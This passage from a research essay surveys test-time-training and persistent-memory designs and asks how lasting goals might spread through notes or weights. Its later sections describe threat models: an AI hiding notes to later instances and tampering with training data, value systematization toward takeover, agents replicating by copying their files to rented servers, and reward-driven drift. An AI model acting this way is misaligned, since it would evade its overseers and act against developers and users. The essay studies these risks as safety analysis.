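where the matrices θ_K and θ_V turn the token into a key and a value.

The model therefore learns in two loops. The inner loop changes W while the model reads. The outer loop is ordinary training, which developers run beforehand to make the whole model better at predicting text. The outer loop sets θ_K, θ_V and the size of the inner steps, and so determines which features of a text the inner loop stores.

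The layer is equivalent to attention without softmax if it uses a plain matrix that starts at zero and computes every gradient at that starting point. Von Oswald and colleagues had found a similar equivalence. The layer improves when later updates build on earlier ones. In a model with 125 million parameters, computing gradients at weights updated every 16 tokens, instead of always at the starting weights, lowered perplexity from 14.05 to 12.35.

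Sun and colleagues tested models with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters and measured only how well they predicted text. With 2,000 tokens of context, the new layers did about as well as a transformer and Mamba, a recurrent model. With 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, they did better than Mamba, whose predictions stopped improving after about 16,000 tokens. The version with a two-layer network made better use of long texts but was still slow to run.

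### Surprise, momentum and forgetting in Titans

A fixed-size memory fills up, so it needs some way to choose what to keep. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, added two terms to the update. With M for the memory's weights, it becomes

S_t = β_t S_{t−1} − η_t ∇ℓ(M_{t−1}; x_t),
M_t = (1 − α_t) M_{t−1} + S_t.

The researchers call the gradient "surprise" because it is large when the memory recalls the wrong value. The momentum term, β_t S_{t−1}, carries some of that surprise to the next tokens, so the model also stores what comes just after unexpected text. The forgetting term α_t sets how much of the memory the model erases at each token. The model computes α_t, β_t and η_t from the text as it processes it.

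Small differences in α greatly change how long the memory keeps a remark that the maintainer makes only once. If α were always 0.01, the memory would keep 37 percent of the remark after 100 tokens and almost none after 1,000. If α were always 0.0001, it would keep 37 percent after 10,000 tokens, which is still a short session for a coding agent. Repeating the remark helps, because a partly faded pair produces an error when it appears again, and the update then restores it.

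The largest Titans models had 760 million parameters. On eight tests of language and common sense, two of the three designs each averaged 52.5 percent and the third averaged 50.9, compared with 48.6 for a transformer and 51.4 for the best rival that combined attention with a recurrent layer. The advantage was much larger when the models had to find information hidden in a long text. In the hardest version, with 16,000 tokens, the best Titans model succeeded 95.2 percent of the time, while the earlier TTT layer and two other recurrent models never succeeded. In a separate long-context test, removing the forgetting term lowered the memory module's accuracy from 92.7 to 85.6 percent, and removing momentum lowered it to 87.1.

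*Titans Revisited* (2025) reports that these results were difficult to reproduce because the original paper came without code and left several design choices open.

*Decision Titan* (2026) puts a Titans-style memory into an agent that learns from recorded behavior (offline reinforcement learning). The agent learned dependencies across long gaps in tests that included a maze task with waiting phases of up to 100 steps. This is a little closer to carrying an instruction than text prediction is, since the agent has to act on what it remembers. Momentum seemed to matter less than in the original Titans work, though there were only two runs without it. Those runs peaked only slightly lower, and the paper attributes the gap to one run with too little training.

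### Memory at several speeds

In most language models, attention responds to every token but keeps nothing after the context is gone, while the feedforward layers store what the model learned in training and don't change during use. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which people keep their old memories but can't form new lasting ones.

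Their model, Hope, fills the gap between the two speeds by replacing each feedforward layer with a chain of blocks that update at different intervals. A block with an interval of C tokens adds up its gradients over those tokens and then changes its weights once. Faster blocks adapt sooner but also overwrite what they hold sooner. The researchers argue that a slower block may still hold what a faster one has lost and help to restore it.

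In Hope, this chain follows a version of Titans that partly sets its own learning rule. Its keys, values, step sizes and forgetting rates all come from memories that change as the model reads. What the model reads early in a session can therefore affect how strongly it stores what it reads later. If this state lasted between sessions, it could carry over both what the model had stored and a tendency to store certain things more strongly.

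For some of their tests, Behrouz and colleagues converted two Llama 3 models, with about 3 and 8 billion parameters, and trained them further on 15 billion tokens. The models then had to learn new categories of text over time, such as 77 kinds of question from bank customers. Hope was the most accurate of the methods compared, including ordinary Llama models that learned from examples in their context. This shows that the blocks can learn new material without losing too much of the old, but sorting bank questions involves no conflict between aims.

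A slow block seems well suited to holding a standing goal. If each of the maintainer's sessions has 20,000 tokens and the slowest block updates once per million, that block would change once every fifty sessions. A single remark would contribute very little to the update, while a preference that affected her requests in most of those sessions would contribute much more. But this works only if the harness keeps the block running from one session to the next. In one version of the design, the faster blocks reset to their starting weights whenever their stretch of context ends.

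### Training on the context itself

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes a nearly standard transformer that can attend only to the last 8,000 tokens. As it reads, the model keeps training to predict each next token and updates its weights after every 1,000 tokens. This inner training loop does not use keys and values. Stacked attention layers can pass forward some information from text that has left the window, and the weight updates are meant to preserve more of it. The model updates one feedforward layer in each block in the last quarter of the network. A second feedforward layer in each of those blocks stays fixed to protect what the model learned in its original training.

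Training on a text usually doesn't have the same effect as having the text in context, as Askell and colleagues' list of numbers showed. Tandon and colleagues deal with this in the outer loop. They treat each training text as if the model were already in use, run the inner updates on it, and adjust the starting weights W_0 to lower

(1/T) Σ ℓ_t(W_{t−1}),

where ℓ_t is the prediction loss on token t and W_{t−1} holds the weights after the updates up to that point. The starting weights thus come to be ones from which a few steps of training are useful. In a small demonstration with no attention layers, updates from ordinary starting weights barely helped, while updates from prepared ones brought the model almost level with full attention. The same sentence can therefore have very different effects on two models, depending on how their developers prepared them to learn.

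The main experiments used models of up to 3 billion parameters and contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. Unlike two recurrent models, the 3-billion-parameter model benefited from longer contexts as much as a full-attention transformer did. It was also 2.7 times as fast as the transformer at 128,000 tokens.

Once the model has written enough tokens to fill a batch, it trains on its own output too. If the maintainer's agent writes twenty small functions in a session and installs nothing, the inner loop will make similar code more likely, whatever the agent's reason for writing it. The agent may have started by following her request, but the updates could add a habit that no longer depends on that request. Tandon and colleagues did not test for this, and within a single session it would be hard to tell whether the habit or the request was causing the behavior.

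### What outlives the session

In Sun and colleagues' design, every new text starts from the same initial weights, W_0. Behrouz and colleagues note more generally in *Nested Learning* that what a model acquires through test-time training does not persist once the context is removed. By default, then, fast weights carry nothing from one session to the next, which makes them less useful for this purpose than even a simple memory file.

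The mathematics doesn't require this, since a harness could save the state and reload it like an adapter or a cartridge. Whoever runs the system decides whether to reset the state, keep one copy per user, or let all users write to a single copy. In a shared copy, the maintainer's dislike of packages could affect strangers' projects, and the strangers' remarks would interfere with hers.

Saving the state would also take the model outside its training conditions. Outer training prepares a model to learn starting from W_0 over texts of a certain length. After a year of sessions, the weights could be far from W_0, and the layers that read them might no longer use them well. This suggests that developers would have to train for persistence rather than just stop resetting the weights.

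### A memory that stays

Jeong (2026), in *Trained Persistent Memory for Frozen Encoder–Decoder LLMs*, built a system that does keep its state. The underlying model is Flan-T5-XL, which has 3 billion parameters in two parts, an encoder that turns the input into vectors and a decoder that writes the answer from them. Jeong froze both parts and added a memory bank P, along with a small trained adapter through which the decoder reads it. He compared six versions. In four of them, the system updates the bank after each turn of a conversation by

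P_t = γP_{t−1} + AᵀV,

where V comes from the current turn, A determines which rows of the bank receive it, and γ is 0.95. A fifth version uses a Hebbian matrix, and the sixth overwrites only a few selected slots at a time. These updates take no gradient steps, so the system is a relative of the TTT layers and not a direct successor. But the bank carries over from one session to the next, and it holds no text that anyone could read.

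Jeong tested it on LoCoMo, a set of long conversations spread over many sessions, with questions about facts mentioned in them. The model saw only the current turn, so any knowledge of earlier turns had to come from the bank. For each question, he measured how much the answer overlapped with the correct one, first with the memory in place (F_mem) and then with the memory emptied (F_empty). The recall rate is the share of the possible improvement that the memory achieved:

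ρ = max(0, F_mem − F_empty) / (1 − F_empty).

With a small bank, three of the six versions recalled almost nothing and the best averaged 11.9 percent. With a bank about ten times larger, all six averaged between 8.3 and 12.1 percent.

These rates probably overstate how much the bank retains. The formula scores a case as zero whenever memory made the answer worse, so random variation alone would produce a positive average. The recall rates for old facts are also suspiciously high. In five of the versions, each turn shrinks everything in the bank by 5 percent, which leaves about two millionths of a fact's original strength after 256 turns. Yet with the larger bank, these versions still had recall rates of 7.6 to 10.3 percent on questions that relied on something at least that old. People in the conversations may have repeated the facts later, or any full bank may change the answers in a way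 that raises the score. The bank was compared only with an empty one. A comparison with a bank filled from a different conversation would have helped to separate these explanations.

A second measure gave a similar result. After 30 sessions, the three versions that worked with a small bank scored between 9.7 and 11.0 percent on the questions that could be answered by then. The model without memory also improved, from zero to 5.6 percent, so only part of the gain can be due to the bank.

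Jeong presents the work as a low-budget pilot, with one model, one dataset and one training run per version. It gives modest evidence that a state nobody can read can improve answers in later sessions. All the questions were requests for information. In his example, a user says "I like reading" in one session and asks what she likes in another. A correct answer shows that the model has kept a fact about her preferences, but not that those preferences motivate it.

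### The inner loss and the model's aims

A model's inner loss does not show what the model aims to do. The loss ½‖Wk − v‖² describes how an update changes a layer's weights, and a model that contains such a layer need not try to reconstruct values in anything it does. The outer loss does not settle the question either. Sun and colleagues' models and the Titans language models learned to predict text, and if such a model recalled "few dependencies", it might only expect the rest of the document to mention dependencies. An assistant that recalled the same preference would probably act on it, because training made it helpful.

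That motivation would be derived, as it is with a note. End-to-end training is the most likely exception, because it changes the same kind of layer as ordinary fine-tuning, which can alter dispositions that don't appear in its training examples. In Vennemeyer and colleagues' experiments, one jailbreak worked increasingly well once harmless fine-tuning reached about 200,000 tokens. Two full sessions of 128,000 tokens would exceed that if the harness saved the weights between them. The comparison is loose, because Tandon and colleagues protect part of the network and prepare the starting weights for such updates, but it is a good reason to test whether the model still refuses harmful requests before keeping the updated weights.

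The main results for all these designs concern prediction, recall, classification, remembering across a delay, or speed. They provide no direct evidence on whether the state changes a model's preferences or safety behavior.

An experimenter could look for such changes by saving two states. One, W_A, would come from a session in which the maintainer asks for few dependencies, and the other, W_B, from an equally long session in which she doesn't. With the same new request c and no record of either session in the context, the comparison is between

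p(install | c; W_A), p(install | c; W_B) and p(install | c; W_0).

The second state is needed because any long session might shift the model's behavior. A gap between W_A and W_B would show that the state had carried the preference. A gap between W_B and W_0 in how often the model refuses harmful requests would show that merely saving the state had changed its safety behavior. Telling the model that the maintainer no longer minds packages would then show, as it would with a note, whether the preference still depended on what she wanted.

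### Removing one preference

A saved state would be much harder to correct than a memory file. In the earlier example, W ended with the rows (0.64, −0.48) and (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the maintainer wants the system to forget her remark about date code. The obvious way is to store the value (0, 0) under the date key, which changes the rows to (0, −0.48) and (0, 0.8). The date key then returns (0, 0), but the configuration key returns (−0.38, 0.64) instead of (0, 1), so removing one preference distorts the other. In a real model, the maintainer would also have to work out which keys the remark had affected.

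Resetting the state to W_0 would certainly remove the preference, along with everything else the model had learned from her. The operator could instead save a copy of the state before each session and restore the last one from before the remark, but the model would lose whatever it had stored since.

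## Which carrier do researchers expect lasting goals to use?

Nobody has published an experiment that follows a goal through months of ordinary use, so researchers who write about lasting goals rely mostly on argument. They tend to expect goals to spread through text first, because agents already share files and conversations. But several would worry more about goals in the weights, or in a memory that people can't read, if developers came to rely on those carriers.

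### Goals that give a reason to pass them on

Alex Mallen argues in Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* that some goals spread better than others. An instance with a long-term goal that calls for influence has a reason to make later instances share it, because they could continue the work, while an instance that only wants to finish its current task has no such reason. If both can write to a memory that later instances read, the long-term goal should spread further, and Mallen thinks many such goals are dangerous.

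In his example, an AI dislikes how its developer handles AI welfare. Usually it makes only small gestures, such as replacing meaningless filler tokens with more pleasant ones. Occasionally it writes a prominent note in a memory that people can't read, so that later instances will care more about AI welfare. Over many sessions, the concern could grow strong enough that the AI secretly acts against the developer, such as by tampering with the data for future models.

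The argument needs four premises. An instance has to acquire such a goal, try to pass it on, and succeed in getting later instances to adopt it, and those instances have to pass it on in turn. A rough calculation of the kind used for epidemics shows how the last three fit together. Let w be the probability that an instance with the goal writes it down, n the number of later instances that read the note, and a the probability that a reader adopts the goal. Each instance with the goal then produces on average

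R = w × n × a

new ones, and the goal spreads if R is above 1. Suppose 50 instances read each note and one in ten adopts its goal. A goal that instances record half the time has R = 2.5, while one that they record 2 percent of the time has R = 0.1 and dies out. These numbers are invented, but they show that wanting to pass on a goal could make the difference.

In support of the first premise, Mallen suggests in Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* that an AI might form ambitious goals only when someone gives it an especially ambitious real-world task. Tests before release could easily miss something so rare. This is plausible, though his closest precedent is only partial. xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X for a time, which Mallen describes as a character trait spreading during deployment, but a persona can spread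 that way without any instance wanting it to.

A little evidence supports the second premise. In Das and colleagues' experiments, the misaligned first instances often tried to save their goals even without a memory tool, though those goals came from a system prompt.

The third and fourth premises are the weakest. Das and colleagues measured whether a successor acted on a goal, but an obedient successor might delete a folder without having any goal for what the next instance does. If successors only obey the note, the goal lasts only one step unless the note also tells them to pass it on.

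In a simple memory file, however, the harness keeps and reloads every entry, whether or not any instance tries to preserve it. The maintainer's "Keep dependencies few" would last as long as a secret ambition. Mallen's argument matters more when space is limited, for example when a consolidation job merges some entries and drops others. Entries that instances repeat or defend would then be more likely to survive. So would useful entries, and a rule that applies to every coding task might outlast an ambition that rarely comes up.

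Mallen points out that reinforcement learning from human feedback gives an instance no obvious way to pass information to later instances unless it is already manipulating its own training. This is because people decide which behavior to reinforce. Fine-tuning on recent code and conversations would work better, since the new weights would be trained on text that earlier instances wrote. A goal that instances spread deliberately would therefore probably start as text, even if it ended up in the weights.

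In the earlier article, Mallen called the risk speculative and said that nobody had seen a clear example. In the later one, he considered spread during deployment the most plausible near-term way for an AI to start working consistently against its developer. An AI that changed after release would avoid most of the developer's tests, which one that became deceptive during training would have to get past. He still thought this quite unlikely with the models of the time, which were too unreliable and too poor at hiding and long-term planning. OpenAI's agents did spread aims through text in July 2026, but those aims were means to a test score that the agents were already pursuing.

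### Conclusions that outlast a conversation

An agent might also change its goals by thinking about them. Until recently, such thinking had no effect beyond the session. Continual learning means that an AI system keeps changing in lasting ways while in use. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026) argues that such a system can save its conclusions in notes or weights, and that a shared memory would then pass them to many instances.

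Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* describes one form this thinking could take. An agent systematizes its values when it comes to treat them as special cases of a simpler, broader value. For instance, some people start with ordinary moral intuitions and become utilitarians, who care mainly about maximizing welfare and explain their earlier intuitions in those terms. Ngo considers systematization the most plausible way for an advanced AI to acquire broad goals that would give it a reason to take over.

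This could happen on a small scale in the maintainer's project. Suppose her agent's memory file tells it to keep dependencies few, test every function and explain unusual code. An instance tidying the file notices that all three rules save work later, and replaces them with "Minimize the work of future maintainers." The new rule fits everything she asked for, but it also gives the agent a reason to delete rarely used features, which she never wanted. The next instance has no record of the original rules.

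Researchers disagree about whether agents will question their main goals. One argument that they won't is that an agent can think about how to achieve a goal without asking whether the goal is worthwhile, and that developers will want agents that don't question their instructions. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* replies that planning often involves asking whether a subgoal is worth pursuing, so a capable agent will have the habit of questioning goals. It acknowledges that this habit might not extend to the agent's main goals, and that several other researchers disagree with its view of what triggers value systematization.

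It lists some situations that might extend the habit. Two trained goals, such as honesty and helpfulness, may conflict, and the agent may respond by ranking one above the other. In an unfamiliar situation, it may be unclear what people would want. Developers may also ask the agent to reflect, as Anthropic does in its constitution for Claude, where it says it hopes Claude will examine its core values and come to endorse them.

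New beliefs are another possible cause. Mallen cites Seth Herd, who has written about how the values of agents with memory might drift or settle into a fixed form. A stored belief could change what an agent effectively values even if no sentence in its memory mentions a value. For example, the philosopher Derek Parfit concluded that personal identity is nothing more than psychological continuity. He inferred that there is no sharp boundary between one's future self and other people, so it makes no sense to care greatly about one's own future and not at all about theirs. Similarly, an AI trained to value conscious welfare might become convinced that consciousness doesn't exist. It might then keep caring about what people ordinarily call consciousness, value something else, or conclude that nothing matters.

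In such a case, the agent would get the belief from the note and the concern from training, so its motivation would still be derived. But the earlier test of derived motivation, telling the agent that nobody had wanted the note, might mislead an experimenter. If the note contains an argument that convinces the agent, learning that nobody wanted the note wouldn't weaken that argument. The agent would keep acting on the note, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that it had acquired a new basic aim. She would also have to refute the argument and see whether the behavior stopped.

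Text suits this kind of change well because it can preserve the reasoning along with the conclusion. A later instance or a person can then check the argument. If training moved only the conclusion into the weights, neither could find a mistake in the reasoning.

### How far an agent can drift

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares carriers by how bounded and how legible their updates are. An update is bounded if it can't take the agent arbitrarily far from the version its developer tested, and legible if people can read what changed. The article describes unbounded, opaque updates as much more dangerous, because nobody could look up a revised goal in a file, easily notice it spreading between instances, or simply delete it.

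Weight updates are more likely to have both problems, but they needn't have either. An adapter can be small and removable, and researchers may find ways to interpret it. Text also has weaknesses on both counts. One way to see this is to measure the distance between the current agent and the tested one, using the KL divergence from context distillation:

D = average over requests x of KL(p_θ(y | m, x) ‖ p_θ₀(y | x)),

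where θ₀ stands for the tested weights, θ for the current ones and m for the notes. If the agent learns only through notes, θ equals θ₀, and deleting m brings D back to zero. While the notes are loaded, though, D can be large. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, a short self-written note turned Claude Sonnet 4.6 from a model that almost always asked before acting into one that usually didn't. Notes therefore don't guarantee a limit on drift so much as an easy way back.

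Drift in the weights is harder to undo selectively, and it can also affect a model's safety training. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, warns that this can happen because no barrier separates the weights that make a model safe from those that make it capable.

Its example is a hypothetical coding assistant that updates its weights according to what satisfies users. Sometimes the assistant refuses a request and the user objects that she is a security professional. Many users who object have good reasons, so the assistant learns to give in. After thousands of such exchanges, it refuses much less often, though nobody attacked it and no instance wanted the change.

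This danger differs from Mallen's because a goal that spreads through notes needs an instance to write it down, whereas training can create a disposition that no instance ever stated. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares the second process to how jobs change people. Someone paid by the hour may become less honest about time, and someone in sales may get better at manipulating people. It also cites a 2026 experiment in which an agent learned to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI writing. We don't know how often real work would push an agent toward bad goals, but Composer's habit of asking questions to avoid penalties shows that training on use can produce unintended tendencies.

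### When the whole character fits in a file

Text is far easier to copy than weights, which is an important exception to the case against weights. *Personality Self-Replicators* (Egg Syntax, 2026) considers agents built on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to tools and lets it run for long periods. A handful of text files, about 50 kilobytes in total, distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another. They include a SOUL.md like the one on the simulated island.

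An agent with access to its owner's account at a hosting company could rent a server, install OpenClaw, copy its files there and start a second agent with the same character. Uploading the files at a slow 10 megabits per second would take about 0.04 seconds. Uploading a model with 500 billion parameters, at two bytes each, would take more than nine days at that speed, and the agent would first have to steal the weights from a company that guards them.

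Copying also makes selection possible, because agents add to their own files and so the copies would differ. A line that happened to make an agent create more copies would become more common even if the agent didn't really want anything, just as a chain letter can spread whether or not anyone believes it.

Egg Syntax considers an agent copying its files less dangerous than a model copying its own weights, and compares it to computer viruses, which are costly but don't threaten civilization. The copied agent still depends on a model that someone else usually runs and could refuse to provide. The agent could switch to another model, but its files might not produce the same character, since models differ in how readily they take on a prompted role. A goal in a text file can reach more places than one in the weights, but it depends more on the model that reads it.

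*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* acknowledges that text is the more dangerous carrier in this respect, but it still gives more weight to the risk of goals spreading through shared memory that people can't read. That seems reasonable as long as the companies that run the models can cut off a runaway agent. Text would become more of a concern if models that anyone can download became good enough to run such agents.

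### Whether text can hold enough

Which carrier lasting goals use will also depend on how developers let their systems learn. Steven Byrnes, quoted in *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, doubts that text can support what he calls open-ended continual learning. By this he means something like what humans have done since 30,000 BC, inventing new fields and then building further fields on them. He believes that language models can't do this at all, but if they can, he expects it to require constant weight updates.

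His reason is that models handle large amounts of interrelated new material poorly when their training data contained nothing like it. Suppose a model's training data contained no linear algebra, and someone put a textbook on the subject in its context. The model would have to understand matrices before it could understand eigenvectors, but it would process the whole unfamiliar book with the same weights for every token it computed. A human student's brain changes as she studies, so a sentence that was meaningless in the first week makes sense in the fourth.

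One might reply that the model could write its own explanations as it went, and that good explanations would make the next step easier. Byrnes's side would answer that these explanations are just more text, which a model with unchanged weights still has to understand. Nobody has run the experiment with linear algebra, so the disagreement is unresolved.

HunterJay argues for using text for more ordinary purposes in *Prosaic Continual Learning*. After each task, the agent would write short memories that stay in its context, such as the language a company prefers, and longer documentation to look up when needed. Suppose a model can read a million tokens, needs half of them for its current task and completes ten tasks a day, each adding 1,000 tokens of memories. The memories would fill the other half after 50 days. By then the developer might have released a better model, which could inherit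 the memories and compress them. HunterJay made up these figures and calls them close to a worst case, since most memories could be short pointers to the documentation.

The two positions are compatible, since Byrnes is talking about centuries of new science and HunterJay about learning a job. Goals usually require little new understanding. "Keep dependencies few" is three words long, and every coding model already has the concepts needed to understand it. Models also already have the concepts needed for "copy your weights to another computer" and most of the other goals that worry researchers. A memory file can therefore hold a goal even if Byrnes is right about science. The exception would be a goal that can't be understood without ideas the model hasn't learned.

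His argument bears on goals indirectly. If the most valuable work requires weight updates, developers will have a reason to make them, and those updates may change goals along with knowledge. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* says companies are somewhat unlikely to publicly release agents with unbounded, opaque updates, especially if text is good enough for most office work. But it predicts that open-source developers will release such agents once continual learning is widespread, and says companies might use them internally for difficult research.

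Notes might also become harder to read. HunterJay suggests training models to write memories by rewarding them when later instances do well and penalizing length. He says this could lead models to write dense notes that people struggle to understand. The training would also teach instances to influence their successors. This would be meant to help with users' tasks, but an instance with an aim of its own could use the same skill.

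### Refusing a note and refusing a habit

Notes seem to be the weaker carrier because a new instance can read a note and reject it, as one instance of Gemini did when it warned its successors about a malicious entry. A trained disposition doesn't come as text that the instance can evaluate in this way. However, the instance judges notes using dispositions from its own weights, so its ability to reject a note makes no difference if those dispositions lead it to accept the note.

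Mallen suggests asking an AI to check its memory for spreading goals, but notes that an AI that endorses such a goal when it reads about it may decide not to report it. His imagined note about AI welfare would be most likely to succeed with a model that already cared somewhat about the subject. A model would then refuse goals that clash with its training but accept those that exaggerate tendencies it already has.

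The earlier experiments suggest that models often follow notes without evaluating them much, although several can evaluate a text when a prompt gives them a reason to doubt it. Training affects this too. HunterJay reports that Claude ignored an irrelevant note, while Kimi K2.5 always found a way to bring it up. This is one user's impression, but it fits the large differences between models in the tests of irrelevant memories. HunterJay's proposed training would include some tasks for which the notes are useless, to teach models when to disregard them.

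To notice a trained disposition, a model would need something to compare it with, such as another disposition that training left intact. A model that has learned to cheat on tests may still value honesty, and may recognize the conflict when it reasons about what it is doing. A record of past behavior could also help. An agent that writes one parser by hand has no reason to suspect a habit, but it would have reason to if its log showed forty handwritten parsers, several of them for users who had welcomed the use of packages. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* similarly lists better explanations of past actions among the benefits of long-term memory, provided the AI is honest.

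These methods fail if training has also changed the standards the model would use to evaluate its own behavior. If those standards no longer count cheating as wrong, neither a log of cheating nor a reminder of the rules would lead the model to flag it as a problem. A copy with the original weights could still flag it, because that copy would evaluate the log by the old standards.

Noticing a habit doesn't remove it, either. Suppose training has taught the maintainer's agent to avoid installing packages, and one instance realizes that she no longer minds them. That instance can install a package, but the next will start with the old habit. To pass on the correction, the first would have to leave a note such as "You tend to avoid packages, but she is happy to have them." The correction would then depend on the harness loading the note and each new instance following it, whereas the habit would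 persist without a note.
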